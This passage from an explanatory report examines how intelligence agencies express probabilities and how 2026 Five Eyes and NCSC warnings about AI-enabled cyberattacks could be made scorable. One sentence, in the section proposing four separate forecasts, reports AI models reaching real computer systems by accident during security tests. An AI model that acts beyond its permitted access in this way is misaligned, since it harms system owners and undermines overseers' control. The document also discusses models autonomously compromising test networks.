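| Range only | 75% |

Among people who saw only a word, the median reading of both "likely" and "unlikely" was close to 50%. About 37% of them answered almost exactly 50%, compared with 9% of those who saw the word and the range. Some of the people who answered 50% may have meant that they did not know. Adding the word to the range provided no useful information, but it did no measurable harm.

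These experiments partly tested whether people could repeat a number that was still on the screen, so the improvement is not surprising. But many people failed to repeat the number, and those who saw only words did much worse. Officials who read intelligence every day may know the scale better than the public, but a public warning has to be clear to people who have never seen the scale.

The British scale also includes an ambiguous phrase, "realistic possibility", which British officials used for some of their forecasts about AI. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that in an online quiz with more than 5,000 participants, interpretations of this phrase varied more than those of any other. The participants chose to take the quiz, so they are not a representative sample, but a phrase that people interested in probability interpret differently is unlikely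 to be clearer to others.

Attack forecasts often require multiplying several probabilities, and single figures are more useful for such calculations than ranges. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* reports experiments in which intelligence analysts and non-experts calculated more accurately with single probabilities than with words. Ranges such as 0.70 to 0.80 did not improve accuracy over words.

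Words also give writers more room to persuade than numbers do. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) found in two experiments that people who had to pass on a numerical estimate chose their words to influence their readers.

### The cost of rounding

Friedman and colleagues tested whether rounding forecasts to a few categories makes them less accurate. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made for an American forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. They calculated the Brier scores, rounded every forecast to the midpoint of its category, and calculated the scores again. Many analysts and scholars argue that world politics is too uncertain for precise numbers. If they were right, rounding would do no harm, and might even help by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

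The study tested several sets of categories. One had seven categories, matching the terms in Directive 203, and another had three, matching low, moderate and high confidence. A third had two, matching phrases such as "we judge", which tell readers only that the analyst thinks something is more likely true than false. The table shows how much worse each set made the score on the median question.

| Forecasters | Seven official terms | Three categories | Two categories |
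|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained teams | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| **All** | **0.9%** | **7.3%** | **22.1%** |

Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers, lost the most accuracy from rounding because they often gave correct forecasts close to 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it does not happen, the squared difference between forecast and outcome is 0.0004. With three equal categories, rounding to the midpoint of the lowest one turns the 2% into 17% and makes the squared difference about 70 times as large. The new figure is still only 0.03, so the percentages in the table make the best forecasters' losses look larger than they were.

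Precision therefore helped, but the official seven-term scale preserved nearly all of the benefit. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief wants to replace the seven categories with four because analysts would find four easier to use. Using fewer categories would probably make the forecasts less accurate, but it might still be an improvement if analysts mostly ignore the current scale.

The calculation assumes that readers interpret each word as the midpoint of its official range, but the reading experiments show that they often do not. Suppose an analyst correctly puts a risk at 30% and calls it "unlikely" on NATO's scale. If a reader knows the scale and takes this as 25%, the expected squared gap between forecast and outcome grows by 0.0025. If the reader takes it as 50%, the gap grows by 0.04, which is 16 times as much. Preventing misunderstanding is therefore a stronger reason to print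 the number than avoiding rounding error.

### The forecasting tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a tournament to find better ways of forecasting. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate daily probabilities for events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by January 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won, and it did so well that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after two years.

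The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers, nearly all with at least a bachelor's degree, and paid them $150 to $250 a year. It randomly assigned them to work alone or in a team, with or without training, so the differences between these groups are good evidence of the effects of teamwork and training.

The online training took up to an hour. It taught people to start from the base rate, average several estimates, use statistical models where possible and watch for biases such as overconfidence. Teams had about 15 members, who shared information and criticized each other's reasoning on a website but did not have to agree on a forecast.

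*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reported results from the tournament's first two years. The table covers second-year questions that stayed open for at least a month. The paper's Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so the table shows them halved, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
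|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks, training alone improved the score by 8%, teamwork alone by 18% and the two together by 28%. The gains varied with the timing, and in the first week the trained teams did slightly worse than the untrained ones. Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* puts the overall advantage of teams at about 10%. People who worked alone but could see others' forecasts did better than those who could not, though not as well as teams.

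Training and teamwork also reduced overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) used three years of data to compare the probability each forecaster gave to the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome occurred.

| Forecasters | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
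| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Moore and colleagues report that forecasters were overconfident by about 3%, and that training and teamwork together cut this to 1%. Training worked mainly by lowering confidence, and teamwork by raising accuracy. The effect of an hour's training lasted for the rest of the forecasting year.

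The volunteers had little overconfidence to correct. A calibration error of four percentage points across all forecasts adds only about 0.002 to the Brier score, while trained teams beat untrained individuals by 0.055 in the middle weeks. Most of the trained teams' advantage therefore probably came from better discrimination.

People who claimed to be certain were the worst calibrated. They were right 84% of the time, while forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. Forecasters in their third year were about as well calibrated as newcomers, and those who rated themselves as experts on a question were not much more accurate than other forecasters.

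### Choosing the best forecasters

After its first year, the Good Judgment Project put its 60 best performers into five elite teams. These teams beat every other group by a wide margin, and in the middle weeks their score was about half that of untrained individuals (lower is better). If their first-year results had been mostly luck, their scores should have moved back towards the average. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that top performers held their advantage two years in a row.

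This was the largest gain in the table, but the best forecasters all went into elite teams, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of selecting able forecasters from the benefit of working together. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) examined 743 participants and linked accuracy to cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork.

### Averaging forecasts and making them more extreme

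For its official entries, the Good Judgment Project averaged many people's forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records. It then moved the average away from 50%.

The last step makes sense to the extent that forecasters have different information. Suppose two people each start at 50%, find separate pieces of evidence and arrive at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone with both pieces of evidence should multiply the odds, which gives 49 to 9, or 84%, but the plain average is still 70%. If both had instead read the same newspaper article, 70% would be right and the correction would make the combined forecast overconfident.

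This method resembles the formula that improved the Canadian analysts' calibration, but it adjusts a group's average forecast rather than one analyst's overcautious forecasts. Applying it to people who all rely on the same source would be a mistake.

*Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* reports the Good Judgment Project's own figures, in which its best forecasts were 35–72% more accurate than those of the other four teams and about 34% more accurate than a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) attribute the project's success to training, incentives for rigorous thinking, elite teams and better ways of combining forecasts. The margins reflect all of these together, so they do not show how much the averaging formula contributed.

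### The dispute over the prediction market

American intelligence agencies also had a prediction market on a classified network. Participants used points to buy and sell shares in possible events, and the price of a share served as that event's estimated probability. The market had thousands of participants, several hundred of whom traded regularly.

Stastny and Lehner compared this market with analysts' reports in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, using probabilities that five experienced analysts inferred from the reports' text. Across 99 questions, the market's probability was on average 30 percentage points from the outcome, while the reports' probability was 42 points away.

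Trading began 13 to 237 days after a report's publication, but Stastny and Lehner found two signs that newer information was not the only reason the market did better. The market's advantage was smallest after the longest delays, when newer information should have helped most, and the reports were still much less accurate when readers took later events into account. The market was not well calibrated either. Of 15 events that it put at 60–80%, only four happened.

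Mandel objected that the comparison could not show the market was better. The readers had also given their own forecasts before and after reading each report, and Mandel calculated Brier scores for all of them.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecast before the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' inference from the report | 0.252 |
| Readers' inference, allowing for later events | 0.238 |
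| Readers' own forecast after the report | 0.150 |

Five analysts working alone matched a market with hundreds of active traders. After reading the reports, they may have beaten it, though the difference could be due to chance. Mandel concluded that the reports scored badly because it is hard to guess a probability from someone else's prose, and that readers fell back on their own opinions. The market's traders also had advantages that report writers lack, such as choosing their questions and updating their forecasts.

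In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied that two forecasts of the same event will be correlated even if neither influences the other. Readers' own forecasts had a correlation of 0.43 with the probabilities they inferred from the reports, compared with a baseline of 0.26 for the probabilities other readers inferred. Lehner and Stastny estimated that readers' opinions explained only about 12% of the variation in the probabilities they inferred. They also said they had meant to score the reports as readers understood them, since readers have no access to what the author privately meant.

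That reply answers the charge of bias fairly well, but it does not explain why individual analysts did as well as the market. The study is good evidence that agencies lose accuracy when readers have to infer a probability from prose, but poor evidence that a market forecasts better than analysts who state a number. To settle the second question, Mandel proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, with some analysts stating their forecasts in the official probability terms and others in numbers.

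Lehner and Stastny suggest that analysts who prefer words to numbers show a draft to a few readers, ask what probability they infer, and rewrite it if the answers differ from what the analysts meant.

### Structured techniques

Directive 203 requires analysts to consider alternative explanations, and many agencies teach step-by-step procedures for doing so. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to keep analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their first idea.

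In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) compared analysts who had just learned this technique with colleagues who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

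Agencies adopted the technique without good evidence that it works. Thomas Fingar, the former head of American intelligence analysis, wrote in 2011 that analysts mostly had no empirical basis for choosing one method over another. The technique might do better on a real case with months of evidence than on a short exercise, and analysts may need more practice with it.

In the tournament's first year, the Good Judgment Project also tested a related technique, scenario training, which taught some volunteers to imagine more possible futures and map them with decision trees. It helped overall, but less than training in probability did. In the middle weeks of a question, people working alone scored 0.200 with either scenario training or no training, and 0.180 with probability training (lower is better). The researchers dropped scenario training in the second year.

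### Government forecasting programmes

In April 2020, Britain started its own forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, which PHIA runs. *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (The Economist, 2021) reports that civil servants, diplomats, police officers and intelligence staff forecast events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by a given date, and that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and elsewhere made more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* explains that participants forecast anonymously, vote for useful comments and attend seminars on the topics. Anonymity may help junior officials disagree with senior ones.

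Cosmic Bazaar had about 2,000 forecasters by February 2023, when it began working with INFER, an American programme. INFER (2023) announced that both would answer the same questions about biofuels, artificial intelligence and the future of the internet, and compare the results. This was one of the few government-backed attempts to apply tournament methods to emerging technology. But the number of forecasters does not show whether Cosmic Bazaar made official assessments more accurate. A tournament can do that only if the analysts who write the assessments use its forecasts.

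INFER has since become the RAND Forecasting Initiative, whose website still listed the joint questions in 2026. The probability scales also remain in use, and British officials applied theirs in the AI warnings of November 2026. Numerical forecasting still supplements ordinary analysis in both countries. American agencies were slow to adopt it, partly because of bureaucratic politics and partly because many decision-makers had little interest in probabilities.

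### From political events to new technologies

The tournament's results may not carry over to warnings about new technologies. Its forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, and most questions closed within a year. IARPA also tried to exclude events with a probability below 10% or above 90%. A forecast of an AI-assisted epidemic in 2028 is much longer-term, and the probability involved is far below 10%.

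Forecasts were much more accurate close to the outcome. In the last week of a question, untrained people working alone scored 0.130, about the same as superforecasters had scored in the first week, a few weeks or months earlier. Methods that work well over three months could therefore lose much of their value over five years, but the tournament was too short to test this.

Quick feedback is also scarce. The average tournament forecaster answered 65 questions, which gave the organizers a reasonable basis for picking the best forecasters. The NCSC made eight key judgements in its 2024 assessment of AI and hacking, and six in its 2025 assessment. Even if every judgement were clear enough to score, collecting 65 at seven a year would take more than nine years, and the technology and the analysts would have changed by then.

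The surveys on AI and biology come closest to testing whether forecasting skill transfers to emerging technology threats. Superforecasters predicted the result of the laboratory trial better than virologists did, but the panel that included the superforecasters expected AI to reach its test scores years later than it actually did.

Some methods depend less on feedback than others. Printing a numerical probability beside a word such as "likely" prevents the same misunderstanding whether the subject is an election or a virus. Averaging forecasts should also help with new technologies if the forecasters have different information and do not all make the same mistake. Training people to start from a base rate is harder to apply to new technologies, because nobody has a long record of comparable AI attacks to count. Selecting the best forecasters is the hardest, because it requires many past forecasts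 on similar questions.

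## How to judge and write an official warning about AI misuse

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six government cyber agencies warned company leaders that AI would soon transform both cyber attack and defence. In the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), they wrote that the most advanced AI models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The warning was short and prominent, but it is hard to score.

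### The Five Eyes statement

The Five Eyes countries, which share intelligence, are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. David Imbordino of the NSA and Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) signed for the United States. One official signed for each of the other countries, including Richard Horne of the NCSC for Britain.

The signatories did not explain why they chose that moment. Dawn's *Five Eyes spy alliance warns AI can outpace cybersecurity norms* (2026) mentioned Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos models were unusually good at finding software flaws. Regan's CNN story, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, noted that the Trump administration had just ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most advanced models. According to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, the administration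 restricted one of those models, Claude Fable 5, because of an Amazon threat report, although older models and open Chinese ones could already do what Amazon described.

Horne's own agency had been more specific a few days earlier. It warned that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit weaknesses in old computer systems across Britain's critical infrastructure, as quoted in a news report republished by Newswav. The forecast has a method, a target and a date, but no probability.

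Journalists disagreed about what would arrive within months. Reuters was cautious in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026), reporting that AI was "poised to supercharge" hacking. CyberScoop and Stanciuc (2026), in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*, took the agencies to mean that dangerous models would soon reach the public. Computer Weekly expected attacks in *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Regan wrote of models that could "overwhelm the defenses of governments and businesses". The Decoder, citing the Guardian, described them as "taking down governments and businesses" in *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*.

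The agencies addressed boards and executives, and wrote nothing about when models would reach the public or about breaching governments' defences. They used "months, not years" a second time to warn that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date that quickly. Dawn and CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* were probably paraphrasing this warning when they reported that AI could soon outsmart "prevailing cybersecurity know-how", but CBS News turned it into a headline about bypassing security systems.

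The agencies share the blame with the headline writers. They never made clear which event "the timeline" referred to, so each journalist had to supply one.

### Testing the claim

| What a scorer needs | What the agencies provided |
|---|---|
| Event | AI "fundamentally transforming" attack and defence, with no threshold |
| Actor | "Malicious actors" |
| Deadline | "Months" |
| Probability | None, though the wording implies near-certainty |
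| Baseline | "Current industry expectations", which they did not describe |
| Evidence | None cited |

"Months" could mean two months or 23. The baseline, which is what companies expect from AI, is a bigger problem because the warning can change it. If companies believed the agencies, they would expect more from AI, and the models might then no longer exceed their expectations.

Suppose the wording meant a 95% chance. If the event was an AI model that could take over a weakly defended company network by itself, Mythos had already done that in a test in April. The squared gap is then 0.0025, but the agencies were describing the past. If the event was an AI attack that overwhelms a government's defences, nobody had reported one by early December. The squared gap will be 0.90 if none comes before the deadline, though the date of that deadline is unclear.

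The agencies could have supported their warning with public evidence, so secrecy does not explain why they gave none. CyberScoop noted that they cited no classified sources and that outside experts had been making much the same argument for months. AISI, part of the same government as the NCSC, had published Mythos's test results and its own estimates of how quickly AI's hacking ability was growing. Readers would have learned far more from two sentences on these findings than from the word "anticipated".

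### The defence that it was a call to action

The best defence of the June statement is that it was a call to action rather than a forecast. It recommended disconnecting systems that do not need to be online, installing security fixes faster, dealing with systems that no longer receive fixes, controlling who can log in, and rehearsing for a breach. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Australia read it this way. She told CNN, in remarks the centre republished, that breaches were a matter of when, not if, "so it's important to get prepared now".

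Most of this advice is sound whether the chance of an AI-run attack is 2% or 80%, because ordinary criminals exploit the same weaknesses. The agencies wrote that the actions were "not new", and CyberScoop reported that the guidance had hardly changed in decades. In September the NSA published further advice on basic precautions that work against AI-assisted attackers, according to its *Press Releases & Statements*.

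The defence works for cheap precautions but is much weaker for expensive ones, such as replacing a factory's old control system, because a company cannot decide on those without knowing roughly how likely an attack is. The agencies also urged leaders to reassess "long-standing trade-offs", which is difficult without an estimate of the odds. And if the advice is decades old, only the statement's urgency is new, and that depends entirely on the forecast.

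### When a small chance justifies action

A simple rule connects probabilities to decisions. Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss it would avoid if the attack came, and p the chance of the attack. The precaution saves p × L on average, so it is worth taking when:

p × L > C, which means p > C / L

L is only the part of the damage that the precaution would prevent. If an attack would cost a company £40 million and a precaution would halve the damage, L is £20 million.

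The table applies the rule to an invented company. The costs and losses are for one year, and each precaution prevents a separate loss.

| Precaution | Cost | Loss avoided | Worth taking if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install serious security fixes within days | £50,000 | £5 million | 1% |
| Replace an unsupported system | £2 million | £20 million | 10% |
| Take a profitable service offline | £12 million | £20 million | 60% |

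If the true chance of an attack is 5%, the company should speed up its security fixes, which would cost £50,000 and save £250,000 on average. It should not yet replace the old system, because that would cost £2 million and save only £1 million on average. If officials exaggerate and say 70%, the company will take all three precautions and lose £12 million on average from the two that are not worthwhile at 5%. If they call the danger negligible, it may not even speed up the fixes.

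The same arithmetic can justify a large public programme. Suppose a successful attack on the power grid would do £30 billion of damage in a year, and a £300 million programme would prevent half of it. The programme is worth funding if the chance of an attack that year is above a threshold of £300 million divided by £15 billion, or 2%. If the chance is 3%, the programme prevents £450 million of damage on average. A 3% chance is a "remote chance" on the British yardstick, so a minister could accurately describe the risk that way and still ask for the £300 million.

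The rule also shows which disagreements matter. If one forecaster puts the risk to the grid at 3% and another at 30%, both should support the programme. The threshold for the company's old system is 10%, so the same two forecasts lead to opposite decisions there, and better evidence would be worth paying for.

A company may sensibly act at a probability below the threshold if one attack would bankrupt it, because it cares more about survival than about average savings. A precaution can sometimes wait for better information if it would cost no more next year. Both considerations belong in the costs and losses, where a board or parliament can debate them, and neither justifies inflating the probability.

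### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

American and British officials were clearer in December about what people did not need to fear. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. One reason it gave was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said jointly that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

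The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but saw "no immediate threat" and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said people "should not worry about their bank account security". Britain kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

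On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to switch their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

| | June | December |
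|---|---|---|
| Who is at risk | Everyone | Mainly holders of sensitive information |
| Who could attack | "Malicious actors" | Probably states, not criminals |
| What is safe for now | Not stated | Bank accounts and the new standards |
| What to do | General precautions | Move to named standards |
| Evidence | None cited | Two companies' findings, with the details secret |

Readers still found the December warnings confusing. The NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the NSA's statement with the joint statement.

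The two are compatible because some data must stay secret longer than other data. The NSA pointed out that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read later. Suppose an agency needs three years to change its encryption and must keep its files secret for ten years after that. If a way to break the old encryption appeared in eight years, it would expose those files but would be useless against a card payment made today. One sentence explaining this would have removed most of the confusion.

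The officials and companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish the methods. That is reasonable while much of the internet still depends on the old encryption, but it left readers to guess. Otto linked the NSA's advice to a separate Anthropic paper, published that week, on the mathematics of the new standards. Whitehouse had to explain that the secret discovery was "not in the same ballpark", and the companies later confirmed that the two were unrelated. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common kinds of encryption.

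Britain's confirmation is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner and Whitehouse did not explain how the agency had established that it was valid. Two rival companies provide stronger evidence. They found weaknesses separately and are spending their own money to replace the affected systems.

"No immediate threat" is also too vague to score. Without revealing anything about the algorithms to attackers, officials could have stated, for example, that there was less than a 1% chance of criminals using these weaknesses to steal from bank customers before the end of 2027.

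### Four forecasts instead of one

The June claim combined several developments that may happen years apart, or not at all. The table separates them into four forecasts that the agencies could have published on 22 June 2026. The probabilities are only illustrations.

| Step | Forecast | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | In a government test, an AI model takes over a simulated company network that has working security controls and no planted way in. It does so without human help in at least half of its attempts. | 31 December 2026 | 60% |
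| Access | Anyone can download a model that takes over The Last Ones, AISI's easier test network, in at least three of ten attempts. | 31 March 2027 | 65% |
| Attempted use | A Five Eyes agency or an AI developer reports a deliberate attack on a real organisation, successful or not, in which AI carried out every step after the first instruction. | 30 June 2027 | 30% |
| Harm | A cyberattack of any kind cuts off power, water, fuel or emergency hospital care for at least 100,000 people in a Five Eyes country for 24 hours or more. | 30 June 2027 | 35% |

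The capability forecast has probably come true, since two OpenAI models broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in every completed run. Anyone writing the forecast today would already know this, so it would not show foresight. But the result does show that the forecast needs to specify whether an unfinished run counts as a failure. Officials should test their criteria on a few past cases before publishing them.

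The access forecast depends on how long open models take to catch up. Even at the longest lag AISI measured in 2025, an open model would match Mythos as of April 2026 shortly before the deadline, and CyberScoop puts the usual lag at six to eight months. The probability is well below 100% because open models may take longer than before to match a model this capable.

Without the word "deliberate" in the forecast of attempted use, a scorer might count the incidents in the summer of 2026 when several AI models reached real computer systems by accident during security tests. The forecast also covers failed attacks, so it would not be scored as a false alarm if good defences stopped them.

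The harm forecast covers all cyberattacks, whether or not the attackers used AI, because investigators often cannot tell whether a person or a model typed a command. Its probability can therefore be higher than that of the forecast for attempted use. Officials can then state how much of the risk they attribute to AI. If they would have put the risk at 25% rather than 35% without AI, they attribute ten percentage points to AI. Nobody can score that estimate directly, but readers can see it and dispute it.

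Readers should not multiply these four probabilities, because the later steps can happen without all of the earlier ones. An attacker can use a commercial model instead of a downloadable one, as the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 showed, and a catastrophe can happen without AI. The steps are separate so that each reader can use the relevant one. A software company should start preparing at the capability stage, whereas a hospital planning for a day without computers mainly needs the forecast of harm.

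A statement based on these forecasts could open like this:

> There is about a 65% chance that, by the end of March 2027, anyone will be able to download an AI model that can take over a small, weakly defended company network by itself. We put the chance of a confirmed attack run entirely by AI before July 2027 at 30%. We recommend that companies still using systems that no longer receive security fixes plan now to isolate or replace them.

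The probability should also appear in the title, where it is most likely to be retained. In November 2026, the NCSC judged that an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure was "highly likely" by 2028, but its own press release, *Cyber chief*, omitted the probability from its title, "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The Straits Times' headline, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), was arguably no worse, though it also omitted the probability.

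### Finding a base rate

Even when a kind of attack is unprecedented and so has no base rate, officials can usually find one for the damage it would do. Suppose the agencies' records showed that a cyberattack had caused an outage as bad as the one in the harm forecast in two of the past ten years. Laplace's rule would then give a (2 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 25%, chance of a cyberattack causing another such outage in the next year. Officials could start from that estimate and explain any change they make for AI.

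The published British figures are not consistent enough for this. In The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), Horne described a fairly steady rate of four nationally significant incidents a week, or about 200 a year. Yet the NCSC's annual review counted only 80 in the year to August 2026. Unless the agency changed its definition, these figures are hard to reconcile. Horne also said that more than 200 incidents had affected critical infrastructure in the year to May, but according to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026), that count included the infrastructure's "supporting ecosystem", which could cover many suppliers.

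A fixed definition would also make other warnings easier to check. In November Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The highest annual total of nationally significant incidents in the last three reviews was 204. Horne could have given the probability that the total for the year to August 2027 would exceed 204 under the definition used for that earlier count.

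Counts of software flaws measure how many are found, not how many attackers exploit. Horne pointed out that the Linux project, which maintains widely used free software, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. That is good evidence that people are finding flaws faster, but Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit them. CISA's review of flaws in the financial years 2024 and 2025, described in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, is meant as a baseline from before AI-enabled discovery became widespread.

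### Assumptions and review dates

Every forecast depends on assumptions, and officials should decide in advance what would make them abandon each one. The NCSC gave no specific trigger for dropping its 2024 assumption that there would be no AI breakthrough. The agencies could have set concrete triggers for the four June forecasts.

| Assumption in June 2026 | Trigger for revision | Forecasts to revise |
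|---|---|---|
| The best models still fail against well-defended test networks | A model takes one over without human help | Access, attempted use |
| Open models remain at least six months behind | An open model completes The Last Ones before October 2026 | Access, attempted use |
| Attackers still need skilled people to direct the AI | Investigators confirm an attack without such direction | Harm |

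The agencies could have two weeks after a trigger to publish new probabilities or explain why they are keeping the old ones. The Zero Energy result would have met the first condition in the table.

The forecasts also need regular reviews, because many small improvements may never set off a trigger. At the faster rate that AISI measured, the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete grows about 1.6-fold in three months and 14-fold in the time between the NCSC's last two full assessments. The agencies themselves warn that assumptions can go out of date in months, so a review every three months would be suitable. A page listing the old probability, the new one and the reason for any change would be enough.

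Frequent revision lets an agency cheat by waiting until an outcome is obvious and then changing its forecast. The scorer should therefore average the squared gap between forecast and outcome over every day the question was open. Suppose an agency says 30% for 300 days and 90% for the last 65, and the event then happens. Its last forecast alone would score 0.01. Its daily average is 0.40, which better reflects the forecast readers had for most of the year.

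### Independent forecasters and a public scorecard

Agencies should not be the only forecasters of the threats they manage, because they may want attention, money or protection from blame. A panel of outside forecasters could answer the same questions before either group sees the other's figures. The panel should include specialists in hacking and people with good forecasting records on other subjects, but no employees of the companies whose models are under discussion. The agencies would still set their own probabilities, but would have to explain any that differed from the panel's by more than, say, 15 percentage points.

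A body outside the agencies, such as a national audit office, should then determine what happened and publish the results. The table shows what a scorecard for the four June forecasts might look like in July 2027. The panel's figures are invented, and so are all the outcomes except the one for capability.

| Forecast | Agencies | Panel | Happened? | Agencies' squared gap | Panel's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
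| Capability | 60% | 45% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Access | 65% | 50% | Yes | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Attempted use | 30% | 20% | No | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Harm | 35% | 25% | No | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.12** | **0.16** |

Here the agencies forecast more accurately what AI could do, and the panel forecast more accurately what attackers did with it. Four forecasts are far too few to show that either group is generally better at one kind of question, but if the pattern held over fifty, readers would know whose figures to prefer for each kind.

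Comparing an agency's forecasts with the panel's also removes the reward for safe claims. An agency that says 99% when the panel says 98% gains almost nothing if the event happens. The scorecard should show every forecast, including those officials later withdraw, and list serious attacks that no forecast covered. Without that list, an agency could improve its record by forecasting only easy questions.

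### Secrecy and hints to attackers

Officials can often publish a probability without publishing the evidence for it. The June forecasts would reveal nothing about sources, because they concern public tests, downloadable models and visible attacks. For more sensitive subjects, the agency could record its forecasts privately and have them scored by people with security clearance, such as members of a parliamentary intelligence committee. The public would see only the number of forecasts and the average score.

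The agency could also deposit a sealed copy of each secret forecast with an auditor and open it once the danger has passed. In the cryptography case, the forecast could include the affected algorithms and an estimate of when an attack would become practical. Outsiders could then check whether the warning was accurate, and nobody could quietly rewrite the forecast in the meantime.

A forecast that names a weak system or describes a new method gives attackers useful hints, while one that describes only an outcome, such as an outage affecting 100,000 people, gives them very little. When a useful forecast has to mention a specific weakness, officials should first tell the people who can fix it and publish later. Some forecasts may have to stay secret for years, but the scorecard should at least include how many there are.

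### Few events and successful defences

Catastrophic attacks are too rare to show on their own how well calibrated an agency is. The agency could forecast many more questions about capability and access, since laboratories constantly test new models. If the NCSC answered 20 small questions a quarter, it would take ten months, instead of more than nine years, to reach the 65 that an average tournament forecaster answered.

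A single powerful model could settle several of those questions at once, so 65 of them would provide less evidence than 65 independent ones. A good record on capability would also not guarantee a good record on harm.

The hardest problem in judging a warning is that it may prompt defences that stop the attack. Officials can partly address this by publishing two probabilities in advance, one for a slow response and one for a fast one. For example, they might put the chance of a serious outage at 40% if large companies typically take more than 15 days to install urgent security fixes, and 25% if they take 15 days or less. At the deadline, the scorer would look up how long companies took and score only the matching forecast.

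This condition is much better than "unless the world acts" because it is measurable and both outcomes count. An agency that wanted credit for preventing an attack would have to say beforehand how much difference it expected the defences to make. If companies installed fixes quickly but serious outages continued at the old rate, the 25% forecast would score badly over several years, and the agency would have to consider whether it had recommended the wrong defence.
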